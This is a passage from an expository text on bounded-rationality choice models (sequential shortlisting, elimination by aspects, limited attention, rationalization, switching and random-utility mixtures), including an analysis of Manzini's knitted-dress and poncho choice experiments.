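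The main rival explanation of preference reversal is hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Its most popular version multiplies all future payments by an extra factor. Manzini and Mariotti point out that this version can explain a reversal only if the earlier payment is immediate at first. Their model doesn't require this. With a threshold of £1, the person in the table would still take £9 in one year over £10 in two, and would switch to the £10 only when both payments were another year away. Hyperbolic discounting also can't explain cycles, because it gives each option a single value.

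One difficulty with the threshold model is that raising the stakes can make a person less willing to wait. If we double both sums, the differences double too, and the person with the £1.50 threshold now takes the smaller sum until it is three years away. Manzini and Mariotti concede that this may seem contrary to introspection, and note that a threshold proportional to the sum would remove the effect.

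The tie-break causes a more serious problem. If people settled close cases by taking the earlier sum, the model would produce reversals in the opposite direction from the usual one, so the evidence on reversals favours taking the larger sum. In Roelofsma and Read's explanation of their cycles, however, people settle close cases by the shorter delay, which makes the cycles run the opposite way from the one above. One fixed pair of criteria therefore can't give the same person both the usual reversal and Roelofsma and Read's cycles, although different people could have different tie-breaks.

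### Elimination by aspects

Psychologists had described choice as successive elimination long before economists characterized the shortlist. In the best-known model, from Tversky's *Elimination by aspects* (1972), each alternative is a set of aspects, such as being a Beethoven recording or costing less than £10. The chooser draws an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every alternative that lacks it. They then draw another aspect from those that still distinguish the remaining alternatives, and continue until one alternative is left.

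*Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) illustrates the model with an example from the economist Gerard Debreu. A shop sells a Debussy suite and two equally good recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Suppose the aspect "Beethoven" has a weight of 50, "Debussy" has 48, and the orchestra on each Beethoven recording has 1. If the shop has only one Beethoven recording, the customer buys it about 52 percent of the time (51/99) and Debussy otherwise. If it has both, the customer still buys Debussy 48 percent of the time, but each Beethoven recording only 26 percent. Adding a near-copy therefore moves the first Beethoven recording from ahead of Debussy to well behind it. The multinomial logit model, a standard model of random choice, can't produce this, because it keeps the ratio between two items' probabilities the same on every menu.

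One difference between elimination by aspects and a rational shortlist method is that chance determines the order of the aspects, so the same person can choose differently from the same menu on different days. Tversky thought of each sequence of aspects as a "state of mind" that fully determines the choice. The arbitrator's criteria always come in the same order, so the arbitrator always makes the same choice from the same menu.

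The other difference is that an alternative has or lacks an aspect regardless of what else is on the menu, whereas Pareto dominance depends on the menu, since a is dominated only when c is available. This is why chance is essential to Tversky's model. If the order of the aspects were fixed, the chooser would rank all alternatives by the first aspect, then break ties by the second, and so on, as in a dictionary. The choices would then follow a single ordering, so they would satisfy IIA and could never form the arbitrator's cycle.

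Kohli and Jedidi prove that elimination by aspects gives the same choice probabilities as drawing a complete order of the aspects and then following it. Since each order of the aspects ranks the alternatives in one way, someone who eliminates by aspects behaves like someone who draws an ordering of the alternatives at random for each choice.

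## Longer sequences, and how shortlisting differs from switching

A shortlist can use more than two criteria. A commuter might compare routes by traffic, then by length, then by scenery. Manzini and Mariotti call a choice function sequentially rationalizable if a fixed list of criteria P1, …, PK, of any length, explains it. Each round applies the next criterion and removes every item that another remaining item beats on it. Formally, let M0(A) = A and Mi(A) = max(Mi−1(A), Pi). For every menu A, the last set MK(A) must contain exactly one item, c(A).

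### A choice function that needs three criteria

Two criteria could not explain the customer who chooses among steak, fish, mushroom pizza and ham pizza, but these three explain all eleven of his choices:

1. Mushroom pizza beats ham pizza.
2. Ham pizza beats steak.
3. The dishes rank steak, mushroom pizza, fish, ham pizza.

| Menu | Left after criterion 1 | Left after criterion 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
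| steak, fish | steak, fish | steak, fish | steak |
| steak, fish, ham pizza | steak, fish, ham pizza | fish, ham pizza | fish |
| all four | steak, fish, mushroom pizza | steak, fish, mushroom pizza | steak |

The ham pizza eliminates steak from the second menu. On the full menu, the mushroom pizza eliminates the ham pizza one round earlier, so steak remains. These eliminations take two rounds, and choosing between steak and fish requires a third.

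Manzini and Mariotti give two other lists of three criteria for the same choices, one in the article and one in the working paper, so the choices don't identify the criteria.

There is a systematic way to find such a list. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, describe a diner who ignores steak tartare in any restaurant that also offers pizza, because pizza is a bad sign about the kitchen. Removing the tartare from such a menu never changes what the diner orders, whether or not that is the pizza. An analyst can build a list by finding a pair of items like this, where removing y from a menu that contains x never changes the choice. The analyst makes "x beats y" the first criterion, sets aside every menu that contains both, and repeats the process with the remaining menus.

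For the customer above, mushroom pizza and ham pizza are such a pair. Once the menus with both pizzas are out of the way, ham pizza and steak are another. One ordering explains the rest. If the search gets stuck while some menus still have two or more items, no list of acyclic criteria can explain the choices. (A criterion is acyclic if its comparisons never form a circle.)

### What no list can explain

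An item that is chosen over every other item in pairs is also chosen from the full menu, however long the list of criteria, for the same reason as with two criteria. The first criterion that ranks the item against a given rival favours the item, so the rival is eliminated before any later criterion could favour it instead.

Adding criteria therefore can't explain the version of Luce and Raiffa's customer who chooses chicken over each other dish in pairs but steak from the full menu. Longer lists of criteria explain no more choice functions than two criteria do when there are three alternatives, and a few more when there are four.

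| Criteria allowed | Choice functions explained, out of 20,736 |
|---|---|
| one | 24 |
| two, both transitive | 192 |
| two | 264 |
| three | 336 |
| four or more | 360 |

Even an unlimited list explains less than 2 percent of the choice functions on four alternatives.

Manzini and Mariotti also note that the chosen item must beat every other item on the menu, either directly or through a chain of pairwise wins. For a similar reason, adding an item that loses to every other item in a pair never changes the choice. This limits which cases of the attraction effect a list of criteria can explain. Suppose a couple takes a small flat over a large one, but takes the large one when a third flat, worse than the large one in every respect, is also available. A list can explain this only if the couple would take the third flat over the small one in a pair.

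### Does it matter whether the criteria are coherent?

Because a criterion need not be transitive, it can be cyclic. A cyclic criterion would remove every item in the cycle if all of them were present, so it can work only if earlier criteria always remove at least one of those items first.

*Choice by sequential procedures* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2013) gives an example with six items in which the second criterion is cyclic: 1 beats 3, 3 beats 4, 4 beats 2, 2 beats 5, 5 beats 6, and 6 beats 1. The six items never all reach the second round, because 1 beats 2 by the first criterion. With two more criteria, this list explains a choice function that no list of acyclic criteria can explain.

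If the list can be as long as we like, requiring every criterion to be transitive doesn't rule out such oddities, because it excludes nothing that acyclicity allows. Apesteguia and Ballester show that any acyclic criterion can be split into criteria that each compare a single pair. An acyclic criterion includes some comparison "a beats b" where b beats nothing. Giving that comparison its own round, just before the criterion's other comparisons, makes no difference, because b would have been removed anyway and would have removed nothing. Repeating this step leaves one pair per criterion, and a criterion with only one pair is transitive.

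Every two-criterion shortlist can also be turned into a list of this kind, even if its second criterion is cyclic, like the one constructed for the arbitrator, but the resulting list can be much longer. As Manzini and Mariotti point out, the judgment that one item is better than 999 others turns into 999 criteria. Nobody would think of those criteria as the person's reasoning, although they explain the same choices.

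### Two transitive criteria

Transitivity does restrict the choices that can be explained when the number of criteria is fixed. With two criteria and four alternatives, requiring both criteria to be transitive reduces the number of explainable choice functions from 264 to 192. Au and Kawai's model, whose second criterion is a complete ordering, explains exactly the same choices as Horan's, whose second criterion can be incomplete.

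Choices can still form a cycle, as the arbitrator's do. They can also cycle in a model of limited willpower, which Horan lists among the applications. Suppose a dieter wants to eat as lightly as possible but can't choose a dish if another on the menu is more tempting by over 3 points.

| Dish | Temptation | Dieter's preference |
|---|---|---|
| salad | 0 | first |
| sandwich | 2 | second |
| cake | 4 | third |

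The dieter chooses salad over a sandwich and a sandwich over cake, but cake over salad, because cake is more tempting than salad by 4. The dieter chooses the sandwich when all three are available, because cake rules out the salad and the sandwich is the best of what is left.

Horan's test looks for two kinds of reversal, each of which reveals one of the criteria:

- **Adding x moves the choice from y to a third item.** Then x beats y by the first criterion. Adding cake to salad and sandwich moves the dieter from salad to the sandwich, so cake removes salad.
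- **The chooser takes x over y in a pair, but removing y from a larger menu that contains x changes the choice.** Then x beats y by the second criterion and not by the first. If x beat y by the first criterion, x would also remove everything that y could remove, by transitivity, and the absence of y would make no difference. The dieter takes the sandwich over cake, but removing cake from the full menu changes the choice to salad, so the sandwich beats cake by preference alone.

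Horan proves that a shortlist has a transitive first criterion exactly when no pair x and y shows both kinds of reversal, and adds a third kind of reversal to test whether both criteria are transitive.

Au and Kawai give a four-item example in which shortlisting fails. In pairs, the chooser takes w over x, x over y, and y over w. From all three, the chooser takes w, but removing x changes the choice to y, so w must beat x by the second criterion. Removing w changes the choice to x, so y must beat w by the second criterion. The chooser also takes x from {x, y, z} but z from {x, z}, so x must beat y by the second criterion. These three inferences form a cycle, so the second criterion cannot be an ordering.

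Au and Kawai show that if a shortlist passes the test, the observer can work out a suitable first criterion from menus of at most four items. With 20 alternatives, 6,175 menus have two to four items, out of more than a million in all.

### Criteria with thresholds

The dieter's first criterion ignores small differences in temptation, just as the threshold model of choice over time ignores small differences in discounted value. Such a criterion is a semiorder, which is always transitive. It gives each item x a score f(x), and x beats y only if f(x) > f(y) + σ, where σ is a fixed threshold.

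Tversky used sequences of semiorders in 1969 to explain cycles in choices between pairs. Manzini and Mariotti extend the idea to larger menus by applying the semiorders one after another, and call the result choice by lexicographic semiorders. They argue that this is more realistic than strict priority. Few people would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars on a house, even if they care most about price.

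Manzini and Mariotti show that, for a finite set of alternatives, sequences of semiorders explain exactly the same choices as lists of acyclic criteria, although Tversky thought such sequences were likely to be too restrictive in many contexts. The result holds even if each semiorder only sorts items into good, neutral and bad, with scores of 1, 0 and −1, and a good item beats only a bad one. This is because any list of acyclic criteria can be split into criteria that each rank one pair, and the criterion "x beats y" is a semiorder in which x is good, y is bad and everything else is neutral.

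The equivalence fails when there are infinitely many alternatives. Number the items 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose that by the first criterion each item beats the next one, and by the second, higher numbers beat lower ones unless the items are neighbours. From {1, 2, 3}, item 1 removes 2 at the same time as 2 removes 3, so the chooser takes 1. If each criterion compares only one pair, 2 has to remove 3 before 1 removes 2, since otherwise 3 would survive and beat 1. In the same way, 3 has to remove 4 before 2 removes 3, and so on. The list of criteria can therefore start with the last pair when there are finitely many items, but an infinite set has no last pair. Manzini and Mariotti prove that no other sequence of semiorders works either.

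### One ordering and a restricted menu

In all these models, some alternatives never reach the final criterion. Two related models also restrict the menu before applying a single ordering, but they don't use a sequence of criteria to restrict it.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) models limited attention by assuming that removing an item the chooser overlooks never changes what the chooser notices. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) regard this as a basic property of any behaviour that comes from inattention.

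This condition is enough to reveal some preferences. If the chooser takes x from a menu, and removing y changes the choice, the chooser must have noticed y and ranked x above it. The model can explain the choices if and only if these inferred rankings contain no cycle.

Limited attention can explain every choice pattern that two transitive criteria can. If a transitive first criterion eliminates an item, removing that item from the menu leaves the shortlist unchanged, because whatever beats the item also beats everything that item beats. The shortlist therefore behaves like a set of noticed items. But limited attention also allows violations of Always Chosen, which shortlists exclude, and it fits 7,776 choice functions on four alternatives instead of 192.

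In the other model, from *Rationalization* (Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, 2013), the chooser has a preference ordering and a set of acceptable reasons, called rationales. The chooser can choose an option only if it is the best on the menu according to at least one rationale, and takes the most preferred of these options. Cherepanov and colleagues mention a manager who would gain from fraud but does not commit it without a convincing rationale.

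Suppose a manager wants to give a contract to a cousin's firm, and can justify a decision only by the lowest price or the highest quality.

| Firm | Price | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| budget firm | £10,000 | 1 |
| cousin's firm | £20,000 | 2 |
| premium firm | £30,000 | 3 |

The manager can choose the cousin's firm for its quality if the only other bidder is the budget firm, or for its price if the only other bidder is the premium firm. But when all three bid, the cousin's firm is neither the cheapest nor the best, so the manager has to pick one of the others. No sequence of criteria could explain choosing the cousin's firm over each rival separately but not when both rivals bid.

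Removing rivals never makes an option harder to justify. So if someone chooses x from a menu but chooses y after other options are removed, they could have justified x both times and must prefer y to x. As with limited attention, choices fit the model exactly when the preferences inferred this way don't form a cycle.

The rationalization and limited attention models can lead to different conclusions about what Luce and Raiffa's customer prefers. According to the rationalization model, he prefers chicken but can't justify choosing it when frog's legs are available. If he also chooses steak over frog's legs when only those two are offered, the limited attention model allows either preference. He may prefer steak but overlook it when frog's legs aren't available, or prefer chicken but overlook it when they are.

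Rationalization is also close to switching. If all the acceptable reasons are complete orderings, every chosen item is the best on its menu according to one of them, so the reasons alone form a rationalization by multiple rationales. The manager has two reasons, and r(c) = 2. The manager's preference determines which of the two orderings applies to each menu.

### Neither family contains the other

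Switching can give a simple explanation of some choices that shortlisting cannot explain at all. Two orderings are enough to explain the version of Luce and Raiffa's customer who violates Always Chosen, but no sequence of criteria can explain his choices. The diner who always takes the second-cheapest wine can also be explained by switching but not by shortlisting, though a long wine list requires more than two orderings.

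Bhardwaj and LiCalzi construct an example in the other direction, with five items and two transitive criteria. The version below uses the investor who drops any portfolio much riskier than another on offer, then picks the one with the highest expected return from those left. "Much riskier" means riskier by more than 20 points.

| Portfolio | Risk score | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 40 | 12% |
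| x2 | 30 | 11% |
| x3 | 20 | 10% |
| e | 15 | 3% |
| d | 5 | 2% |

The three risky portfolios are too close together to remove one another. Portfolio e removes only x1, and d removes both x1 and x2.

| Menu | Removed for risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | nothing | x1 |
| x1, x2, x3, e | x1 | x2 |
| x1, x2, x3, e, d | x1, x2 | x3 |

All three menus contain x1, x2 and x3, and the investor chooses a different one of these options from each menu. As with the recruiting officer's hires, each choice needs its own ordering, so switching requires at least three orderings.

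The same construction works for any number n in place of three. There are n risky portfolios x1, …, xn, each a little safer and less profitable than the one before, with all their risk scores within the threshold of each other. There are also n − 1 safe portfolios with low returns, e1, …, en−1, where ek is just safe enough to rule out the k riskiest. The investor first chooses from a menu of all the risky portfolios and takes x1. Adding e1 moves the choice to x2, adding e2 moves it to x3, and so on until xn is the only risky portfolio not ruled out. The investor has chosen n different portfolios that were all available every time, so switching requires at least n orderings.

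It also requires no more than n orderings. One ordering for each risky portfolio, with that portfolio at the top, explains every choice of a risky portfolio. The ordering that starts with xn ranks the safe portfolios next, from highest to lowest return. Nothing removes xn, so the investor takes a safe portfolio only when xn is not on the menu, and this ordering explains those choices too.

There are 2n − 1 portfolios. With 1,999 portfolios, r(c) = 1,000, although the investor uses just two criteria, risk and return. An analyst who measured rationality only by r(c) would badly misjudge this investor.

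If the number of orderings is limited to any fixed K of two or more, neither family therefore contains the other. Two orderings can explain the choices of Luce and Raiffa's customer, but no sequence of criteria can. Two criteria are enough to explain the choices of an investor with K + 1 risky portfolios, which would need more than K orderings. The limit is essential because N − 1 orderings can explain any choices among N alternatives, including all those made by shortlisting.

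The arbitrator's and the dieter's choices each fit both shortlisting and switching among a few orderings, although Bhardwaj and LiCalzi describe the two as "generally incompatible".

Manzini and Mariotti also define a hybrid, in which the chooser has two criteria but can apply them in either order, depending on the menu. They left open exactly which choices it can explain, but it can explain every choice that switching between two orderings can. If both criteria are complete orderings, whichever comes first leaves only one item, so changing the order amounts to switching. The hybrid also includes every two-criterion shortlist, since the chooser can use the same order for every menu. It is therefore much harder to refute than shortlisting with a fixed order. With four alternatives, it allows at least 17,664 choice functions, compared with 264 when the order is fixed.

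## How well the models fit human choices

The counts of choice functions show what each model allows, but not which patterns people produce. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Özgür Akgün and Georgios Gerasimou tested shortlisting and limited attention on data from two online experiments by Paola Manzini. Her participants came from Ravelry, a social network for knitters and crocheters.

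In the first experiment, 277 people, mostly older women, chose among four knitted dresses, once from each of the 11 possible menus of two or more dresses. In the second, 336 people chose among five knitted ponchos, but from only 16 of the 26 possible menus: the ten pairs, the five menus of four, and the full set. Everyone received a knitting pattern as a reward, and some also won yarn.

A single ordering per person explained every choice made by 195 people (70.4 percent) in the dress experiment and 169 people (50.3 percent) in the poncho experiment. Someone choosing at random would fit an ordering about once in 900 attempts with the dresses and once in 44,000 with the ponchos. Akgün and Gerasimou concentrated on the other 82 people in the dress experiment and 167 in the poncho experiment.

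### Perfect fits by people and by random choosers

The models tested include shortlisting, limited attention, and a variant of limited attention called overwhelming choice, in which people can miss items because a menu is too long. In this variant, people who notice an item on a large menu also notice it on every smaller menu that contains it.

A model that allows more patterns will fit more people even if it is wrong, so Akgün and Gerasimou also simulated 10,000 random choosers for each experiment. The table gives the share that each model fits perfectly, excluding people whose choices fit a single ordering.

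| Model | People, dresses | Random, dresses | People, ponchos | Random, ponchos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortlisting, both criteria transitive | 4.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| shortlisting, any two criteria | 4.9% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| overwhelming choice | 62.2% | 34.7% | 62.3% | 20.9% |
| limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |

The limited attention model fits nearly everyone, but it also fits more than a third of the random choosers in the dress experiment and all of them in the poncho experiment. The fact that it fits every participant in the poncho experiment is therefore no evidence for it. The shortlisting model fits only 4 people in the dress experiment and 16 in the poncho experiment, but it fits random choosers far less often.

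### Two measures of predictive success

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed two measures of fit, the difference r − a and the ratio r/a, where r is the share of people a model fits and a is the share of random choosers it fits.

| Model | Difference, dresses | Ratio, dresses | Difference, ponchos | Ratio, ponchos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortlisting, both criteria transitive | 0.04 | 6.3 | 0.09 | 56.1 |
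| shortlisting, any two criteria | 0.04 | 4.1 | 0.09 | 31.9 |
| overwhelming choice | 0.27 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| limited attention | 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

Limited attention ranks first by difference for the dresses and overwhelming choice does for the ponchos, but shortlisting ranks first by ratio for both. The difference favours models that fit many people, while the ratio favours models that seldom fit by accident. A model that fits 5 percent of people can't have a difference above 0.05, even if it fits no random choosers, and one that fits 37 percent of random choosers can't have a ratio above 2.7, even if it fits every person.

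Akgün and Gerasimou report that the top rankings are statistically secure, with a range of 5.9 to 6.8 for the leading ratio in the dress experiment. This range is much too narrow, because the ratio depends on four people. Sampling error in that count alone gives a range of roughly 1 to 11, which includes the ratio for limited attention. Shortlisting's lead in the poncho experiment is large enough to remain statistically secure after the same correction.

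The differences also change when we put the consistent choosers back in, which we can do because all these models allow choices that fit one ordering. For the dresses, the difference becomes 0.71 for transitive shortlisting, 0.70 for a single ordering and 0.61 for limited attention, which drops from first place to third. For the ponchos, overwhelming choice still has the largest difference, 0.60, followed by transitive shortlisting with 0.55 and a single ordering with 0.50.

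### Near misses and slips

A single careless click can prevent a model from fitting a person's choices perfectly. Akgün and Gerasimou therefore also computed a distance score, the smallest number of those choices that would have to change for the model to fit perfectly.

In the dress experiment, 56 of the 82 inconsistent people are one change away from fitting a single ordering. Shortlisting, which allows a second criterion, fits 4 people perfectly and another 53 with one change. That total of 57 is only one more person than with a single ordering.

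To check whether a score could be due to luck, Akgün and Gerasimou accepted only people who scored better than the 2.5th percentile of the random choosers. The table gives the share of people with inconsistent choices who passed this test.

| Model | Dresses | Ponchos |
|---|---|---|
| one ordering, with errors | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| shortlisting, both criteria transitive | 5% | 64.6% |
| shortlisting, any two criteria | 5% | 9.6% |
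| overwhelming choice | 0% | 0% |
| limited attention | 0% | 0% |

Nobody can pass under either attention model, because far more than 2.5 percent of random choosers score zero. Most of the 64.6 percent for transitive shortlisting are near misses, since 93 of the 167 people need one change.

The high scores of limited attention look less impressive because the model also fits almost any single slip. Suppose someone ranks the dresses 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst and makes exactly one mistake across the 11 menus. Of the 17 possible mistakes, only taking 4 over 3 in a pair still fits a single ordering, but the other 16 all fit limited attention perfectly. For example, if the person takes dress 3 from the menu of 1, 2 and 3, the model implies that 3 ranks above 1 and 2, and that 1 ranks above 4. These rankings contain no cycle, so the choices fit the model.

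Limited attention is therefore certain to fit the 56 people who are one change away from an ordering, whatever caused the odd choice. It fits 19 of the other 26, or 73 percent, which is still about twice the rate for random choosers. The model may therefore describe some of these people, but the overall rate of 91.5 percent overstates its success.

Two of the 16 mistakes, choosing dress 4 over dress 1 or over dress 2 in a pair, also fit shortlisting perfectly. If all visible mistakes were equally likely, about 7 of the 56 people would look like shortlisters by accident, but only 4 people in the whole experiment do. People probably make such large mistakes less often than small ones, but mistakes could still explain all 4 cases.

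Ties may also explain some apparent reversals. A person who likes two dresses equally might take one from the pair and the other from a larger menu, which looks like a reversal if each menu allows only one choice. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 laboratory subjects choose several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximizing a single preference with at least one tie, and typically more than three. Manzini's participants chose only one item from each menu and saw each menu only once, so their data can't distinguish ties from slips or from a stable second rationale.

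### How many explanations fit one person

A model may fit a person's choices perfectly in many ways. For example, twelve pairs of criteria explain the arbitrator's choices of a over b, b over c, c over a, and b from all three. In all twelve, c beats a by the first criterion and a beats b by the second. In three of them, the first criterion ranks no other pair. In the other nine, b also beats c by the first criterion, so the second can rank b against c, and a against c, either way or not at all.

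Akgün and Gerasimou reduce such lists by preferring explanations closer to ordinary maximization. They drop a pair of criteria if another pair that fits contains all of its comparisons and at least one more. For limited attention, they drop an explanation if another has the same preference ordering but assumes that the person notices more. They apply the rule for criteria separately within three groups, which leaves five of the arbitrator's twelve pairs: one with transitive criteria, three with acyclic but intransitive criteria, and one with cyclic criteria.

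Without the separate groups, the rule would discard the true explanation. The only transitive pair is the arbitrator's actual procedure, Pareto dominance followed by fairness. If we add "b beats c" to the Pareto criterion, the new pair still explains every choice and contains more comparisons. Preferring more complete criteria is a reasonable way to shorten a list of explanations, but it is not evidence about how the person chose.

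The next table gives the average number of explanations per person, among the people each model fits. For the model with one ordering, it counts the orderings that need the fewest changes.

| Model | Dresses, before | Dresses, after | Ponchos, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortlisting, both criteria transitive | 24 | 4 | 32 |
| shortlisting, both criteria acyclic | 480 | 12 | 95 |
| shortlisting, any two criteria | 768 | 32 | 640 |
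| overwhelming choice | 664 | 11 | 53 |
| limited attention | 1,932 | 8 | 79 |
| one ordering, with errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Before the reduction, nearly 351,000 versions of limited attention fit one person's choices in the poncho experiment. In the dress experiment, limited attention was the only one of the three models that fit the choices of 26 people. After the reduction, these people had an average of 4.4 explanations each, and two of them had only one.

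For almost all of these people, a single ordering fits once one or two choices are changed, and the median number of best-fitting orderings is one. Accepting a few errors therefore usually gives an analyst a definite answer about what someone prefers, instead of the long list that results from requiring a perfect fit. That answer could still be wrong, because a person with two rationales also has a best-fitting single ordering.

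### Missing menus

De Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, point out that when data are incomplete, a model must both reproduce the observed choices and be able to produce a choice from every unobserved menu. Suppose a theory holds that people never choose an item that another available item beats, and someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. The theory seems to fit if a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. But then each item is beaten by another, so the theory allows no choice from the menu of all three.

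The same problem affects the 100 percent figure for limited attention in the poncho experiment. Suppose someone makes these six choices, all from menus that Manzini used.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 4, 5 | 5 |

Removing poncho 2 from the full menu changes the choice from 1 to 3, so the person noticed 2 and prefers 1 to it. Removing 1 and 4 from the third menu changes the choice from 2 to 3, so the person noticed at least one of the removed ponchos and prefers 2 to it. That poncho can't be 1, because the person prefers 1 to 2, so 2 ranks above 4. In the same way, the last two choices imply that 4 ranks above 1 or 2. But 1 and 2 both rank above 4, so limited attention can't explain these choices.

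The second step relies on the menu of 2, 3 and 4, which nobody faced. If the person had noticed neither 1 nor 4, removing 1 would not have changed what they noticed, and neither would then removing 4. Akgün and Gerasimou's program enforces the attention condition only on observed menus, so it accepts the pattern. Several percent of random choosers would make these choices under some numbering of the ponchos, so the correct share for random choosers is below 100 percent. The correct share for people may be lower too.

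The dress results don't have this problem, because the participants saw every menu. The results for shortlisting with transitive or acyclic criteria don't have it either, because once every pair has an observed choice, such criteria always leave exactly one item on any larger menu.

### The cost of testing a shortlist

Demuynck (2011) proved in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior* that testing whether three or more criteria in sequence can explain a set of choices is NP-complete. For two criteria, the published results conflict. Demuynck's working-paper version gives a quick test for any collection of menus, but De Clippel and Rozen prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a quick test that is always correct probably doesn't exist.

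A small example shows that the quick test accepts too much. Suppose an observer sees only these four choices:

- x from {x, y}
- y from {x, y, z}
- z from {z, w}
- w from {x, z, w}

The person takes x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, so the first criterion must remove x from the larger menu, and only z can have removed it. By the same reasoning, the last two choices require x to remove z by the first criterion. Since x and z can't remove each other by the same criterion, no shortlist explains these choices. They still satisfy the working paper's condition, because it rules out a conflict only when the menus from which the person takes one item together cover a menu from which the person takes the other.

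Testing whether a shortlist fits becomes easy if the data include every pair, and every menu of three whose pairwise choices form a cycle. Whenever the person rejects an item x that beats the chosen item in a pair, something else on the menu must have removed x in the first round. De Clippel and Rozen try to build a ranking that supplies all these removals. They put an item at the top if nothing needs to remove it, cross off the removals it can account for, and repeat with the remaining items. A shortlist fits exactly when they can place every item this way.

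The poncho experiment lacks the menus of three, but five items are few enough for a computer to handle. Five ponchos allow 59,049 possible criteria, or about 3.5 billion pairs. The constraint solver doesn't check these pairs one by one. For instance, when someone chooses x from a menu that includes y, the solver immediately discards every first criterion by which y beats x. Apart from the simulations of random choosers, the calculations for both experiments took a few hours on a laptop.

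### Measuring r(c) in people

No published experiment appears to report r(c), the smallest number of orderings, for individuals who chose from every menu. The closest is a 2010 study by Dean and Martin. According to Liang, it counted the orderings behind individual choices over lotteries.

In Manzini's dress data, r(c) = 1 for the 195 consistent people and r(c) = 2 for the 56 people who are one change away from an ordering, because one ordering explains ten of their choices and a second explains the remaining one. The other 26 people need two or three orderings, since three can explain any choices among four dresses. At least 91 percent of the participants need no more than two orderings. But two orderings can explain 85 percent of all choice functions on four items, so this is almost no evidence about whether anyone switches between them.

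Models that apply criteria in sequence are easier to refute than models that switch between the same number of orderings. In Demuynck's simulations of people choosing at random from six large menus, two criteria could not explain the choices of 91 percent of the simulated people, compared with 77 percent for two orderings. Five criteria still could not explain the choices of 78 percent.

Experiments with more alternatives would be a harder test of the models. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) prove in *Bounded rationality is rare* that, for most models of this kind, the share of choice functions the model can explain goes to zero as the number of items grows. However, their result concerns choices from every possible menu, and ten items make 1,013 menus of two or more.

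## Drawing an ordering at random

The people in Manzini's experiments saw each menu only once. When researchers offer the same menu many times, people's choices often vary, so the data are rates, such as choosing a over b in 67 percent of trials. A choice function can't represent such rates.

### Mixtures and noise

In a mixture of orderings, a fixed probability distribution assigns a weight to each ordering. For each choice, the person draws one ordering from this distribution and takes the menu item it ranks highest. The rate at which the person chooses a over b is therefore the total weight of the orderings that rank a above b. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak studied this model in 1960.

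The alternative is one ordering plus independent noise. In a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each option has a fixed value, but the person perceives it with a random, normally distributed error and chooses whichever option seems better. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a strength s, and the person chooses a over b with probability s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)). If a, b and c have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the person chooses a over b 67 percent of the time, b over c equally often, and a over c 80 percent of the time.

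Economists use "random utility" for both kinds of model, and the two overlap. Each set of perceived values ranks all the options, so someone in Thurstone's model also behaves as if they drew an ordering at random. Conversely, if the errors for different options can be correlated, fixed values plus noise can produce the same choice rates as any mixture of orderings. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) attributes this converse to Block and Marschak.

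The models differ when the errors are independent and equally spread. How often someone chooses a over b then depends only on how much better a is than b, and rises with that difference. If a is better than b and b is better than c, the difference between a and c is at least as large as either of the other two. The choices therefore satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if someone chooses a over b and b over c at least half the time each, they choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. A mixture of orderings need not satisfy this condition.

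### Two mixtures that noise can't imitate

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an adviser who meets a student three times a week. The student always offers two of three places, and the adviser picks the one closer to where she has just taught.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni center | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni center |
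| Friday | coffee shop | alumni center | library |

If the student offers each pair equally often on each day, she takes the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she follows a coherent ordering every day. They violate even weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that someone who chooses a over b and b over c at least half the time also choose a over c at least half the time.

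A mixture can also violate the strong condition without any cycle. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, retell an example by the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child hesitates between a bicycle and a pony. Offering a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, doesn't end the hesitation, although the child would always take it over the plain one. Suppose the child's ordering is bicycle with bell, plain bicycle, pony 60 percent of the time, and pony, bicycle with bell, plain bicycle the other 40 percent. The child then always takes the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, and takes the plain bicycle over the pony 60 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to always take the bicycle with the bell over the pony, but the child does so only 60 percent of the time.

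### The bound that every mixture must meet

A mixture of orderings cannot produce every possible set of choice rates. Consider the statements "a ranks above b", "b ranks above c" and "c ranks above a". No ordering satisfies all three, because they form a cycle. Every ordering satisfies at least one, because otherwise it would contain the reverse cycle. The rate for each statement is the total weight of the orderings that satisfy it, so the three rates must sum to at least 1 and at most 2.

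Regenwetter and colleagues contrast the student's adviser with a second adviser, who chooses a over b and b over c 90 percent of the time, and a over c 70 percent of the time. The second adviser looks more consistent, but no mixture of orderings can explain these choices.

| Chooser | a over b | b over c | c over a | Sum | Weak condition | Strong condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, strengths 4, 2, 1 | 67% | 67% | 20% | 1.53 | holds | holds |
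| child with bicycles and pony | 100% | 60% | 40% | 2.00 | holds | fails |
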